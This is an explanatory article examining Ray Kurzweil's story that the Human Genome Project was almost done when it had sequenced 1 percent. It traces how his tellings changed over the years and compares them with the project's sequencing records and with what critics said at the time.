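# Ray Kurzweil's claim that the Human Genome Project was halfway done at 1 percent

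## The story Kurzweil tells and how it has changed

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and author who writes about the future of technology. He built an early machine that reads print aloud to blind people, later went to work at Google, and has predicted since 1999 that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. Much of his case rests on the claim that people, including scientists, expect progress to continue at its recent pace, when the pace keeps rising. One of his favourite examples is the Human Genome Project, the public international effort to map and sequence human DNA. By his account, critics wrote the project off when half its time had passed and it had covered only 1 percent of the genome, but it was nearly done at that point.

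Kurzweil gave the fullest version in a November 2017 Wired interview, *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders and AI ethics* (Thompson, 2017). Asked to explain his main thesis, he began with the genome. He said that scientists had collected 1 percent of it after seven years, halfway through the project. "Mainstream critics" took this as proof of failure and said "it's going to take 700 years just like we said". Kurzweil recalled that his own reaction had been "We're almost done", since a total that has reached 1 percent needs to double only seven more times to cover the whole genome. He said the amount had been doubling every year and continued to do so, and the project finished seven years later.

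Sequencing DNA means working out the order of its chemical letters. The human genome has about 3,100 million letters, or 3,100 megabases. The project began in 1990 with a fifteen-year plan. According to the notes to Kurzweil (2007), a printed lecture, the US Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health coordinated it, the Wellcome Trust in Britain became a major partner, and Japan, France, Germany and China were among the other contributors. In June 2000 the project announced a working draft, a rough sequence with gaps and errors. It declared the job complete in April 2003, about two years early.

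Thompson asked about Kurzweil's thesis, the law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that each generation of a technology supplies better tools for making the next, so progress grows exponentially. Any single method follows an S-curve, in which growth looks exponential at first and then levels off as the method reaches its limits. Kurzweil argues that a new method then takes over and the larger trend continues.

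### Two sums from the same 1 percent

The critics in the story extrapolate linearly, assuming that each year will bring the same amount of progress as in the past. At 1 percent every seven years, the whole genome would take 700 years from the start, or 693 more from the day of the complaint.

Kurzweil starts from the same figure but doubles it each year, so 1 percent becomes 2, then 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and a seventh doubling would take it to 128, past the end. Going from 1 to 100 percent takes log₂(100), or about 6.64, doublings, so yearly doubling would finish the job in about six years and eight months. The project would still look bad for much of that time. After three years, with ten of its fifteen years gone, it would be 8 percent done. More than a third of the genome would be sequenced in the last eight months.

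Both sums are correct, but they make different assumptions about the years ahead, and the 1 percent figure alone doesn't show which assumption is right. A project could reach 1 percent after seven years by adding the same small amount each year or by doubling each year, but only the one that keeps doubling is almost done. The 2017 telling therefore depends on the claim "It had been doubling every year."

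### What "halfway" means

In several earlier tellings, Kurzweil also says that scientists had sequenced one ten-thousandth of the genome around 1990. Going from there to 1 percent is a hundredfold increase, or about 6.64 doublings, and going from 1 percent to the whole genome is another hundredfold increase. At 1 percent, the project is therefore halfway in doublings, although 99 percent of the letters are still missing.

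"Halfway through the Human Genome Project" can also simply mean that half the scheduled time has passed, which would be seven and a half of the fifteen years, or about 1998. The two meanings refer to the same moment only if the doubling time, the time the total takes to double, stays constant throughout and the project finishes on schedule. A project that moves slowly for years and then speeds up sharply will have completed far fewer than half its doublings when half its time has passed.

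Kurzweil was finding the halfway point by counting doublings well before he applied the idea to the genome. In the 2001 essay he retold the story of the inventor of chess, who asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Halfway through the board, the inventor has about 4 billion grains, or one large field's worth. That is roughly one four-billionth of the full reward, which is about 18 million trillion grains. Kurzweil placed computing at about that halfway point, with slightly more than 32 doublings since the Second World War.

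Kurzweil's genome numbers fit together well. Suppose the project sequenced one ten-thousandth of the genome in its first year and doubled its output every year after that. It would have sequenced 1.27 percent in total after seven years and 82 percent after thirteen, and it would have finished early in the fourteenth. This nearly matches the story he told in 2017, but it is only a model, and the sequencing records may or may not follow it.

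### The tellings in date order

In the 2001 essay, the critics object at the start of the project rather than halfway through, pointing out that at the speed then possible the job "would take thousands of years". Kurzweil adds that the fifteen-year project nonetheless finished slightly ahead of schedule. The essay is dated January 2001, more than two years before the project was declared complete, so he presumably meant the working draft. He also wrote that the project had begun fourteen years earlier, which would be 1987.

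In Kurzweil's 2005 version of the story, the critics are more specific and less wrong. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes biochemists who in 1990 doubted that anyone could sequence the genome in fifteen years. They had just spent a year on "a mere one ten-thousandth" of it, and "even with reasonable anticipated advances" they expected the rest to take a century or more. At a constant speed, the whole genome would have taken 10,000 years, which agrees with the "thousands" in the 2001 version. A forecast of one century therefore assumes work about a hundred times faster on average. These biochemists expected improvement but underestimated it, which is a subtler error than the straight-line extrapolation Kurzweil attributed to the critics in his 2017 version.

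Two short versions from about the same time also mention doubts only at the start of the project, and neither has sceptics returning partway through to say they had been right. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an undated interview on the business writer Tom Peters's website about the then new book, Kurzweil said the project was controversial because scientists had sequenced only 1/10,000 of the genome in 1989, and that it finished on time "because it kept doubling every year". In *The near-term inevitability of radical life extension and expansion*, Kurzweil (2006) wrote that the project "seemed impossible in 1990", given that sequencing HIV had taken fifteen years.

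The sceptics do come back in a lecture Kurzweil gave on 20 July 2005 in Lincoln, Vermont, at a workshop on the ethics of nanotechnology. The organiser, Terasem, printed it in its journal a year later. In this version (Kurzweil, 2006), mainstream scientists first say the job will take "a hundred years at least". Ten years later the sceptics are "still going strong", because the project has finished only 2 percent. Kurzweil replies that the last several doublings take a project from 1 percent to 100.

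These figures are harder to reconcile with his own rule. Yearly doubling from one ten-thousandth gives about 10 percent after ten years, five times the 2 percent he reported. To finish in the remaining five years, the project would have needed 5.64 doublings, so growth would have had to speed up just after the sceptics spoke. Ten years from 1990 is also 2000, when the project announced its working draft.

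Exactly a year later, on 20 July 2006, Kurzweil spoke at the same workshop and told the story differently. In the printed text, Kurzweil (2007), the sceptics return after seven and a half years, "halfway through the 15 year project", when one percent is done. "But if you double one percent seven more times you get 100 percent," he said, adding that this was what happened. Compared with the 2005 version, the scene is set two and a half years earlier and the share completed is half as large, which makes the arithmetic work out neatly. None of the earlier tellings described here combines the 1 percent, the half-spent schedule and the seven doublings.

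Small differences in wording may not be meaningful, because both Terasem texts are adapted from talks and contain errors. The printed 2006 lecture says the project ended in 1993, though a footnote correctly gives 2003. But an error of that kind is unlikely to have changed "10 years" and "2%" into "seven and a half years" and "one percent".

Kurzweil kept using the new form. In *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth*, a profile in the May 2007 issue of Fortune, O'Keefe (2007) quoted him as saying that "after seven years only 1% of it was done", that critics "said it would be impossible", and that seven yearly doublings finished the project "right on schedule". O'Keefe added that Kurzweil thought technology as a whole was near a similar 1 percent point. In an open letter of August 2010, Kurzweil went further and described the project as "declared a failure". He gave the 700-year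 figure later, in the Wired interview.

The critics' estimate changes more than any other part of the story. It goes from thousands of years to a century or more, then to "impossible", and ends at 700 years. In the 2017 version the critics say "just like we said", although they don't say 700 in any earlier version. Seven years divided by 1 percent is exactly 700, so the number looks more like Kurzweil's own calculation, attributed to the critics, than something he remembered hearing. He never names the critics, calling them "mainstream scientists", "skeptics", "biochemists" or simply "the critics". His own quick reply, "We're almost done", is absent from every version between 2001 and 2007. Documents from the 1990s would have to show whether anyone, including Kurzweil, said such things at the time.

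The 1 percent also measures different things in different versions of the story. In 2017 it is the share of the genome that scientists had "collected", but in the 2006 lecture it is the share of "the project". The project also included making maps and developing methods, so 1 percent of it need not be the same amount of work as 1 percent of the sequence.

Kurzweil has not always used the example since. *The Singularity is Nearer*, published in 2024, opens by restating the law of accelerating returns and notes that the cost of sequencing a person's genome has fallen by about 99.997 percent since the 2005 book. Neither its introduction nor its first chapter contains the story of the critics at the project's halfway point. Kurzweil also left the story out of a talk he gave in Barcelona in March 2025, which is transcribed on the LifeArchitect.ai page *Ray Kurzweil*. His evidence for exponential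 growth in that talk came mainly from the price of computation since 1939.

### The lily pads

By July 2006, Kurzweil's genome story included a calculation he had already published in a story about lily pads. On page 8 of *The Singularity Is Near*, a lake owner worries that lily pads, which double every few days, will cover the water and kill the fish. After months of watching, the owner sees that they cover less than 1 percent of the lake, decides it is safe to take a holiday, and returns a few weeks later to find the whole lake covered and the fish dead. Kurzweil notes that seven doublings had multiplied the pads 128-fold.

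The biochemists appear five pages later, on page 13, in a passage that includes neither the 1 percent figure nor a count of doublings. A year later, the genome story had both. Kurzweil told the parable and the genome story often and close together, so he may have carried the parable's numbers into the history, though he has not said so in any of these tellings. He may also have come across a real figure of about 1 percent for the late 1990s. Or he could have calculated it from the starting figure and the yearly doubling, without looking at any sequencing records. Under steady doubling, the share completed at the midpoint is always the square root of the share at the start, and the square root of one ten-thousandth is one hundredth, or 1 percent.

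Another of his anecdotes changed in a similar way. In the 2001 essay and the 2005 book, a Nobel laureate on a panel says that self-replicating nanotechnology is a hundred years off, and gives no reason. In the July 2005 lecture, Kurzweil (2006) retold what appears to be the same exchange, but there the laureate is a biologist whose reason is his intuition that "we've solved 1% of the problem over the last year". At 1 percent a year the whole problem would take a hundred years, by the same arithmetic that turns 1 percent in seven years into 700 years.

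## How much of the genome was sequenced, and when

Public databases did hold about 1 percent of the human genome around the beginning of 1997, a little over six years after the project started and about six years before it finished. Over those last six years, the total doubled roughly once a year on average, though it grew much faster at first than at the end. Kurzweil's figure for 1990, one ten-thousandth of the genome, is harder to confirm.

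### Who counted, and by what rule

The best running count of the human sequence in public databases is a web page that Jared Roach started as a side project while he was a graduate student in Leroy Hood's laboratory at the University of Washington. The last version, Strategic Genomics' *How much of the human genome has been sequenced?*, dates from 2006. Roach knew of no other historical record, since other tallies generally gave only the current total.

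JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, relied on Roach's page when it evaluated the project for the Department of Energy. JASON (1997) put the total sequenced at about 80 Mb on 20 November 1997, with 97.3 percent of the genome still to do, and reported that 40 Mb of that had been added in the previous six months. The total in May 1997 was therefore about 40 Mb, or 1.3 percent of the genome.

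The May figure is less reliable than the November one. In Strategic Genomics' *Methods*, Roach called it the data point he trusted least, because the database sometimes returned fewer records than he had requested. A breakdown by length in JASON's report gives 38.66 Mb, which fits the May figure, although the nearby text has 80. The breakdown is probably an older count that nobody replaced when the text was updated. It comes from Roach's page, as the May figure does, so it isn't independent evidence.

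Roach counted only unbroken stretches of at least 10,000 letters that laboratories had completed, edited, annotated and submitted to GenBank, the public DNA database. This cutoff excluded a large number of short fragments, many only a few hundred letters long. The choice of cutoff also affects the answer. In JASON's breakdown, stretches of at least 1,000 letters add up to 50.5 Mb, or 1.7 percent of the genome, while stretches of at least 100,000 add up to 16 Mb, or 0.5 percent.

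*Toward a Complete Human Genome Sequence* (1998), a progress report from the Sanger Centre in Britain and Washington University in St. Louis, put world output at 190 Mb in September 1998. Around the end of that year, Felsenfeld, Peterson and colleagues (1999), in *Assessing the Quality of the DNA Sequence from The Human Genome Project*, counted 227 Mb of finished sequence in stretches of more than 30,000 letters. Finished sequence has no gaps and at most one error in 10,000 letters.

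The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) ran the National Institutes of Health's share of the project. Its *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Announces "Working Draft" of Human Genome* (2000) gave 85 percent of the genome as assembled and 24 percent as finished. Walgate's *Public or private?*, reporting from the London press conference on the day of the announcement, gave 87 percent as sequenced. NHGRI's fact sheet *Human Genome Project* gives 92 percent of the whole genome as sequenced by the end of the project.

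| Date | Public human sequence | Share of genome | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | about 40 Mb | 1.3% | Finished, stretches of 10,000 letters or more (inferred from JASON) |
| 20 November 1997 | about 80 Mb | 2.7% | Same rule (JASON) |
| September 1998 | 190 Mb | about 6% | Stretches over 10,000 letters (*Toward a Complete Human Genome Sequence*) |
| Around the end of 1998 | 227 Mb | about 7.5% | Finished, stretches over 30,000 letters (Felsenfeld and colleagues) |
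| 15 March 2000 | 571 Mb | 19% | Finished, 10,000 letters or more, overlaps subtracted (Strategic Genomics) |
| June 2000 | – | 24% | Finished only (NHGRI) |
| June 2000 | – | 85–87% | Draft and finished together (NHGRI, Walgate) |
| April 2003 | about 2,850 Mb | 92% | Finished, as a share of the whole genome (NHGRI) |

Scientists in the 1990s usually divided by a round 3,000 Mb rather than 3,100, which barely changes the percentages, but leaving out unfinished data lowers them a lot. When Felsenfeld and colleagues made their count, the databases held another 153 Mb of unfinished human sequence, which would raise the total to almost 13 percent. The gap was far wider in March 2000, when NHGRI's *Two Thirds of Human DNA Script Deciphered by Human Genome Project* (2000) counted 2,178 Mb, nearly four times Roach's finished total for the same month.

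### The doublings

Any two rows that use roughly the same rule give a doubling time. From 20 November 1997 to 15 March 2000, the finished total grew from 80 to 571 Mb, a factor of 7.1. That is log₂(7.1), or about 2.8, doublings in just under 28 months, or about one every ten months. Just before that period, the total had doubled in six months. From March 2000 to April 2003, it doubled 2.3 times in 37 months, or once every sixteen months.

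From May 1997 to April 2003, the average doubling time was eleven and a half months. Kurzweil's yearly doubling is therefore about right as an average, although growth was faster than that until 2000 and slower afterwards.

The laboratories worked faster after March 2000, even though the doubling time grew longer. They added about 740 Mb of finished sequence a year, compared with about 210 Mb a year in the previous period. But a total that has reached 19 percent can double fewer than two and a half more times before it reaches 100 percent, however fast the work goes.

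Growth looks even faster if draft sequence is counted. NHGRI's total was 2,178 Mb in March 2000, about twice what it had been four months earlier. The share of the genome sequenced rose from 1 percent in early 1997 to 85 percent in June 2000, which is 6.4 doublings, or about one every six months. This somewhat overstates the growth, because only the 2000 figure includes unfinished sequence.

The date when the project reached 1 percent, or 30 Mb, can only be estimated. It was around March 1997 if the total was already doubling every six months before that May, or around December 1996 if it was doubling once a year. Either way, the project had begun in October 1990 and was a little more than six years old. It ended in April 2003, after about twelve and a half years, so 1 percent fell close to the midpoint. No one could have known that then, because the official schedule still ran to 2005.

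Kurzweil's two periods of seven years add up to fourteen, about a year and a half longer than the project took. The total sequenced was a little over 2 percent at exactly seven years, in October 1997, and about 3 percent or slightly more at seven and a half years, the point he used in his 2006 lecture. These errors are small for an anecdote. His 2005 lecture was much further off. In it he gave the figure as 2 percent after ten years, but the project had finished 24 percent by June 2000 and had a draft of most of the rest.

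### One ten-thousandth in 1990

One ten-thousandth of the genome is about 300,000 letters. In the 2005 lecture, Kurzweil portrayed scientists as saying they had collected this much "around the world", using the most advanced equipment. Roach's counts don't go back before 1995, so they can't be used to check this figure.

Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, three of the project's leaders, recalled in their retrospective *The Human Genome Project* that even the best-equipped laboratories of the mid-1980s could produce only about 1,000 letters a day. At that rate, one laboratory would need about 300 days to sequence one ten-thousandth of the genome. One ten-thousandth is therefore a plausible yearly output for one good laboratory, which is close to how Kurzweil used the figure in his 2005 book.

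Kurzweil's figure of one ten-thousandth looks low as a world total. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Genome 1989-90 Program Report* (1990) put the number of human genes available as identified clones at about 2,000. If researchers had sequenced only 1,000 letters from each, they would have had 2 Mb, almost seven times Kurzweil's figure. This is only suggestive, because a cloned gene had not necessarily been sequenced, and Roach's rule would exclude most such short pieces. The figure might still be right if only long stretches are counted, even if it is wrong for all sequenced human DNA.

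The starting figure affects whether the amount sequenced "had been doubling every year" before it reached 1 percent, as Kurzweil claims. Starting from 0.3 Mb in October 1990, the total needed seven doublings to reach 40 Mb in May 1997, or one every eleven months, which matches his claim. Starting from 3 Mb, it needed fewer than four, or one every 21 months. In that case, 1 percent would have been only about a third of the way in doublings, and the fast growth that followed would have been a change from the earlier pace. The records after 1997 support his account of the later growth well, but his account of the growth before 1 percent depends on an unconfirmed starting figure.

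### Why the pace rose

The project did not plan to sequence much human DNA in its early years. In March 1990 the U.S. Department of Energy planned to start with physical maps, which put pieces of DNA in order along the chromosomes. Intensive sequencing would wait for "more accurate, rapid, and economical technologies". Meanwhile, researchers would sequence a small number of genes and other interesting regions.

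The targets were correspondingly low. JASON listed a goal of 80 Mb of human sequence by September 1998, which is less than 3 percent of the genome after eight years. But the 1993 plan had set 80 Mb for all organisms combined, so the human target was even lower. Human sequence alone reached 80 Mb ten months early. Having only 1 or 2 percent of the genome sequenced in 1997 therefore didn't mean the project was behind its targets.

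The percentage of the human genome sequenced also leaves out much of the early work, which was on other organisms. Researchers published the first complete genome of a free-living organism, a bacterium, in 1995, followed by yeast and then the worm *C. elegans*. The worm's genome is about 100 Mb long, more than all the human sequence in Roach's November 1997 count. The Sanger Centre and Washington University used essentially the same method for human DNA as they had for the worm. By September 1998, they had together finished 98 Mb of human sequence, about half of the world's total.

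*Toward a Complete Human Genome Sequence* describes how output rose at these two centres. Technicians modified their sequencing machines to run 96 samples at a time instead of 48. Better dyes and enzymes let them read more usable letters from each sample, and robots took over much of the preparation. Each change was modest, but their effects multiplied. By NHGRI's figures, the project assembled 12,000 letters a minute in March 2000, twenty times its rate three years earlier. That is a doubling about every eight months.

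The work also became more concentrated, with five large centres producing about 82 percent of the draft. In the Sanger Institute's *Public Consortium Launches Final Phase of Human Genome Sequencing* (2000), Eric Lander, who directed one of the centres, credited advances in automation, computing and organisation.

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter's new company, Celera Genomics, set out to sequence the human genome privately, in competition with the public project. Celera broke the whole genome into small fragments, read them, and used computers to put them back together. *The Celera paper* (Weitzman, 2001) reports that the company did this in nine months with 300 machines, though it also used the public project's data.

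The public project brought its dates forward twice. In October 1998 it moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003 and planned a draft by the end of 2001. At a meeting in Houston in February 1999, Francis Collins, who led the American effort, proposed having the draft ready by spring 2000. Collins and colleagues wrote that output would have to grow tenfold within a few months, although attempts to increase it more than two- or threefold in a year had "nearly always failed". The new capillary sequencing machines on which the plan depended worked badly for the first few months. The centres still announced the draft in June 2000.

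Aiming for a draft made the speed-up easier because it put off most of the finishing. JASON had found that some centres spent up to half their effort on assembling and finishing sequence. The speed-up also needed money. In fiscal 1997, the Department of Energy had spent $29 million of the $78 million for its whole genome programme on production sequencing. The draft cost about $300 million worldwide and, according to the Sanger Institute, took fourteen months, up to May 2000.

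It is impossible to measure how much of this acceleration was due to Celera. Russo's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* describes a talk in which Robert Waterston, who directed the Washington University centre, attributed it to better machines and Celera's announcement. Celera was a competitor, so he had little reason to flatter it. The science writer Michael Marshall took a similar view of Venter's influence in KQED's *What Did Mapping The Genome Get Us?*, a radio discussion broadcast in May 2026 after Venter's death. But the Sanger Centre and Washington University had proposed a faster programme in 1995, and most of the necessary technology existed by 1999. Celera probably brought forward a scale-up that some of the public scientists already wanted. Budgets, deadlines and competition contributed a good deal to the doublings of 1998 to 2000, as did better tools.

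### Cheaper letters and more of them

In the 2005 lecture, Kurzweil said that the cost of sequencing a letter of DNA had dropped from $10 in 1990 to 2 cents in 2004, and he presented a graph of these prices as showing that genomic data doubled every year. But a 500-fold drop over fourteen years means the price halved about every nineteen months, so by his own figures it fell more slowly than the data grew.

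The project's figures show a similar gap. JASON put the best price in 1997 at $0.50 per letter. NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) puts it at under $0.09 by November 2002, so the price had halved about every two years. Capacity rose from roughly 100 Mb a year worldwide, not all of it used for human DNA, to more than 1,400 Mb a year. Both later figures were far better than the goal of 500 Mb a year at $0.25 per letter.

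Capacity rose fourteenfold while the price fell by a factor of five or six, which implies that spending rose about two and a half times. At these prices, running at full capacity would have cost about $50 million in 1997 and $126 million in 2002.

That split is rough. JASON warned that laboratories' cost claims were hard to compare, especially between countries that fund research differently. The $0.50 was also the best price available, and a joint European and Japanese project on a bacterium had just paid more than $2 a letter. If the typical laboratory paid well over $0.50, cheaper sequencing explains more of the growth than this calculation suggests. The $300 million spent on the draft is more direct evidence that funding also contributed. A budget can't keep doubling for as long as a technology can keep improving, so growth that depends on both is less likely to last than the smooth curve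 implies.

### What "finished" left out

When the project declared itself complete on 14 April 2003, its sequence covered 99 percent of the gene-containing part of the genome, but only about 92 percent of the whole genome. Fewer than 400 gaps remained, compared with about 150,000 in the draft. Most of the missing DNA was heterochromatin, long stretches of highly repetitive DNA, such as those at the centres of chromosomes, that contain few genes and that the methods of the time couldn't reliably read.

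The project's leaders had stated this exception by 1998. A note to that year's goals, reproduced by NHGRI, defined the finished genome as the part that technology at the time could stably copy and sequence, with the caveat that the repetitive regions might not be done by 2003. By then, eight years into the project, the definition of success had narrowed from the stated aim, which JASON quoted as "determining the complete sequence".

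On 31 March 2022, the Telomere-to-Telomere consortium, an international group formed in 2019, announced the sequence of the missing part of the genome. *The complete sequence of a human genome* presents 3,055 Mb without gaps, covering every chromosome except the Y. It adds nearly 200 Mb of new sequence, including 99 newly predicted genes that may code for proteins. *Recent insights into crosstalk between genetic parasites and their host genome* reports that repeats make up 92.4 percent of the previously missing sequence.

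Repeats are difficult because a short read from one copy looks much like a short read from another, so a computer can't reliably place either. The best machines of 1997 read 700 to 800 letters at a time. *Beyond the Human Genome Project* explains that the consortium combined highly accurate reads of about 20,000 letters with less accurate reads of 100,000 to more than a million.

Going from 92 to 100 percent of the genome is 0.12 of a doubling, which would take about six weeks at one doubling a year. It took almost nineteen years, because the last 8 percent was much harder to sequence than the rest and few people needed it urgently.

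This does little to weaken Kurzweil's main point, because at 1 percent the project was about six years from delivering nearly all of the sequence that biologists wanted, to a standard its leaders had set in advance. It does count against the literal claim that seven doublings took the project to 100 percent. It also shows that the calculation assumes every percent of the genome takes the same amount of work.

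## What critics and Kurzweil said at the time

Many biologists opposed the Human Genome Project when it began, mainly because they thought the money would do more good elsewhere. Around its midpoint, in 1997 and 1998, well-informed people doubted that it would meet its 2005 deadline, and some newspapers wrote as though a private rival had already beaten it. But no critic has turned up who said at the time that the project would take 700 years. Two passages about the project in Kurzweil's book from that time also don't suggest that it was almost done.

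### The opposition of 1990

In early 1990 Martin Rechsteiner, a biochemist at the University of Utah, sent colleagues across the United States a letter that began "The human genome project: mediocre science, terrible science policy." In the online exhibit *The Human Genome Project is simply a bad idea*, Utz counts 55 people at 33 institutions who joined the campaign by writing to the acting director of the National Institutes of Health.

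All of them objected to the cost, an expected $3 billion over fifteen years. John Hildebrand, a neurobiologist at the University of Arizona, called the project a "flagrant waste of Federal research funds". Many wanted the money to go to smaller projects proposed by individual scientists. Mary Sue Coleman, a biochemist at the University of Kentucky, expected most of the sequencing to be uncreative work that would do little for the careers of the young researchers who did it. Janet Stavnezer of the University of Massachusetts wrote that about 95 percent of the genome doesn't encode proteins and "is junk as far as we can tell". The Nobel laureate Christian Anfinsen wanted to start with the parts of the genome related to disease.

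These arguments are about whether the sequence was worth having, so finishing it quickly doesn't answer them. Someone who thinks most of the genome is junk has as much reason to object to sequencing it in 15 years as in 700. Stavnezer later changed her mind and called the project "most important and wonderful", but she credited what biologists had learned from the data, not the speed of the work.

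In July 1990, Rechsteiner and Bernard Davis, a Harvard microbiologist, testified against the project at a Senate hearing, according to *Notes from a Revolution*, a retrospective on the project in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Davis argued that no organised project was needed because individual researchers, working as they always had, would map and sequence the genome anyway. This is almost the opposite of saying that the job would take centuries, though Davis may have been far too optimistic.

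### Forecasts of a century or more

Other scientists did doubt that anyone could do the work in a reasonable time. David Baltimore, another Nobel laureate, estimated in the mid-1980s that sequencing the genome would take 100 years. According to Issues in Science and Technology, many agreed with him, and the estimate would have been about right if the technology had stayed as it was in 1985. The estimate also depends on the number of laboratories. At 1,000 letters a day, the rate Collins remembered for the best laboratories of that time, one laboratory would need about 8,200 years, so finishing in a century would take about 82 laboratories.

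Baltimore's estimate fits Kurzweil's 2005 versions well, since the critics in them expect the work to take a century or more. It fits the 2017 version poorly because Baltimore made it about a decade before the midpoint, put the time at 100 years rather than 700, and soon became a supporter who helped win over others. The figure also comes from an account written long afterwards that doesn't quote Baltimore.

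Other sources also record early doubts about feasibility. In *Gene Sequencing*, an early letter to The Scientist, Kushner accused the project's supporters of underestimating its cost and the time it would take. Biologists had not yet sequenced even *E. coli*, whose genome is less than a seven-hundredth the size of ours. Washington University's *Failing to imagine the consequences of the Human Genome Project* lists inadequate technology among the early objections. Collins, who supported the project from the start, told WHYY's *25 years later* (2025) that the first obstacle was that it was "just technologically impossible". Kurzweil is right that scientists doubted the project's speed at the beginning.

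The Los Angeles Times' *First, You Need the Right Tool* did print a figure in the hundreds of years. It calculated that one laboratory sequencing 25,000 letters every day would need 328 years. Kurzweil's 700 years comes from the same kind of calculation, but the newspaper's figure was meant to illustrate the size of the genome, and nobody was proposing to leave the work to one laboratory.

### The JASON panel's worry

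The most useful evidence from the midpoint is the JASON report of late 1997, commissioned by the Department of Energy. Steven Koonin led the study, and the physicist Freeman Dyson contributed. At that point, 97.3 percent of the genome still had to be sequenced. JASON found it "sobering" that finishing by fiscal year 2005 would require sequencing an average of 400 Mb a year, about four times the world's capacity at the time. Laboratories would have to process 50,000 samples a day.

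Put another way, the panel said, if capacity was 50 Mb a year in fiscal 1998, it would have to double every 18 months for the next seven years. That is 4.7 doublings, or a 25-fold increase. The panel was plainly worried about the deadline, but it was asking whether capacity would grow fast enough, not assuming that the laboratories would stay at their current speed.

The JASON panel noted that the 80 Mb in the databases had taken twenty years to accumulate, an average of 4 Mb a year. The table uses the panel's figures to show how much the time needed for the remaining 2,920 Mb depends on which of four assumptions is used.

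| Assumption in November 1997 | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| Same yearly output as the average of the past twenty years (4 Mb) | 730 years |
| Same yearly output as in the past six months (80 Mb) | 37 years |
| Output starts at 50 Mb a year and doubles every 18 months | just over 7 years |
| Total sequenced doubles every year | just over 5 years |

The project actually took five years and five months from that date. The first row is close to Kurzweil's 700 years, so a pessimist could have produced his figure from data in the report. But the panel didn't do this calculation, and in the same sentence as the 97.3 percent figure, it noted how fast the total had grown in the past six months. Even a strict linear extrapolation from that pace gives 37 years.

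The people running the project were already planning for exponential growth. The Joint Genome Institute, the Department of Energy's new "factory scale" sequencing centre, expected its capacity to rise from 57 Mb a year in fiscal 1998 to 250 Mb in fiscal 2001, a doubling every 17 months. It expected its cost per letter to fall from $0.60 to $0.10 over about the same period.

They couldn't know whether the technology would allow this. JASON reported that most observers thought "significant technology advances" were necessary to meet the deadline, and it judged that none of the new methods under development was ready for a large scale-up in the near future. It recommended improving the existing method in the meantime and spending about 50 percent more on the alternatives, which had received only $1.7 million from the Department of Energy in fiscal 1997.

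World sequencing capacity rose about fourteenfold in the five years to November 2002, or one doubling every 16 months, slightly faster than the panel's requirement. The observers had said that the deadline depended on better technology, and better technology arrived, so this growth doesn't show that they were wrong. Issues in Science and Technology credits the new capillary sequencing machines in particular, without which the work would have taken "many more years".

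### The newspapers of May 1998

The Whitehead Institute's sequencing centre, one of the project's largest, came close to failing at about this time. Lauren Linton, who joined the centre in October 1997, told WHYY that it was due to lose its place in the project the following February because its costs were too high and its output too low. Her team reorganised the work, and the centre survived. This harsh judgement applied only to that centre, not to the whole project.

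On 9 May 1998, Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced the venture that became Celera. They planned to sequence the genome in three years for about $200 million. The public project still aimed to finish in 2005 and expected its last phase of sequencing to cost about $1 billion.

*Random Shotgun Fire* (Goodman, 1998), an editorial in Genome Research, complained that the first newspaper articles presented Venter's plan "as if it were a fait accompli" and called the public project a waste of money. The New York Times of 11 May described the public side as "having forfeited the grand prize of the human genome sequence" and suggested that Congress should be equally happy to pay for similar research on mice. Goodman called this "sloppy news coverage at best and horribly biased at worst". The project's leaders denied conceding anything, and the Wellcome Trust added £110 million,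 doubling its funding for human sequencing.

This is the closest match for the scene Kurzweil describes. The project was seven years and seven months old, almost exactly the age he gave in his 2006 lecture, and a leading newspaper was writing it off. The reporters underestimated the public laboratories, but they weren't predicting centuries of slow work. They thought the public project had lost because someone else was about to sequence the genome much sooner.

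Many of the doubts scientists had that month were about Venter's plan. Goodman reports that Phil Green, a specialist in assembling DNA sequences, estimated that Venter's method would leave the genome in pieces averaging only 40,000 to 50,000 letters, with many genes garbled or incomplete. Linton and Venter criticised how the public project was run. Linton recalled to WHYY that it was "ripe for a takeover", and Venter, who was sure that sequencing could go faster, compared it to a government make-work scheme.

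### The 700-year critic

None of these people gives a figure of 700 years, or says at the midpoint that the slow start had proved the early sceptics right. Someone else may have done so. The natural places to look are the news and letters pages of Science, Nature and the daily papers from 1997 and 1998, though a remark at a conference may not have been recorded.

Later recollections are weak evidence on this point. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) recalls that many people thought the project was "lagging behind predictions". But the post credits the example to Kurzweil and appeared in the same month as his open letter saying that critics had declared the project a failure, so it may just repeat his account.

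The charitable reading is that Kurzweil was paraphrasing an attitude. People often invent a quote to sum up what "everyone" was saying, and he was speaking in an interview, not writing a history. Scientists had doubted the project's speed in the 1980s, and most informed observers in 1997 thought the 2005 deadline depended on advances that nobody had yet made. On this reading, he combined the two groups.

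Grouping the early critics with those of 1997 makes the critics look more foolish than they were. Baltimore had changed sides years earlier, as had David Botstein, a geneticist who in 1986 had warned against the "mindless big science of sequencing genomes". The people who were worried in 1997 had a better argument than the one Kurzweil attributes to them, and they had already allowed for exponential growth.

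### Kurzweil's own forecast

Kurzweil also says he saw at the time that the project was almost done. *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he was writing in 1998 and published in 1999, gives the project's expected completion date in its glossary as "around the year 2005", the official target. In the second chapter, he writes that scientists are "in the process of writing down" the human genetic code, and that working out how it functions is "a slow and laborious process that we are just beginning".

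The last remark is about understanding the genome, not sequencing it, so it doesn't contradict his later story. But neither passage mentions yearly doubling, mistaken critics or an early finish.

Kurzweil had the ideas he needed to make the forecast. The same book tells the story of the chessboard and the grains of rice, and explains that exponential growth is so slow at first "as to be virtually unnoticeable". If he had applied yearly doubling to the total in JASON's report, he would have predicted that the project would finish in early 2003, about two years ahead of the official schedule and within a few months of the actual date.

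Most authors wouldn't use a glossary to dispute an official schedule, and Kurzweil may have made the prediction elsewhere in the book, or in a talk or conversation. But the earliest of his accounts described above dates from January 2001, seven months after the project announced its working draft. Unless an earlier text turns up, the only evidence that he thought "We're almost done" at 1 percent is his own recollection in 2017, about twenty years later.

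## The story as an argument about AI progress

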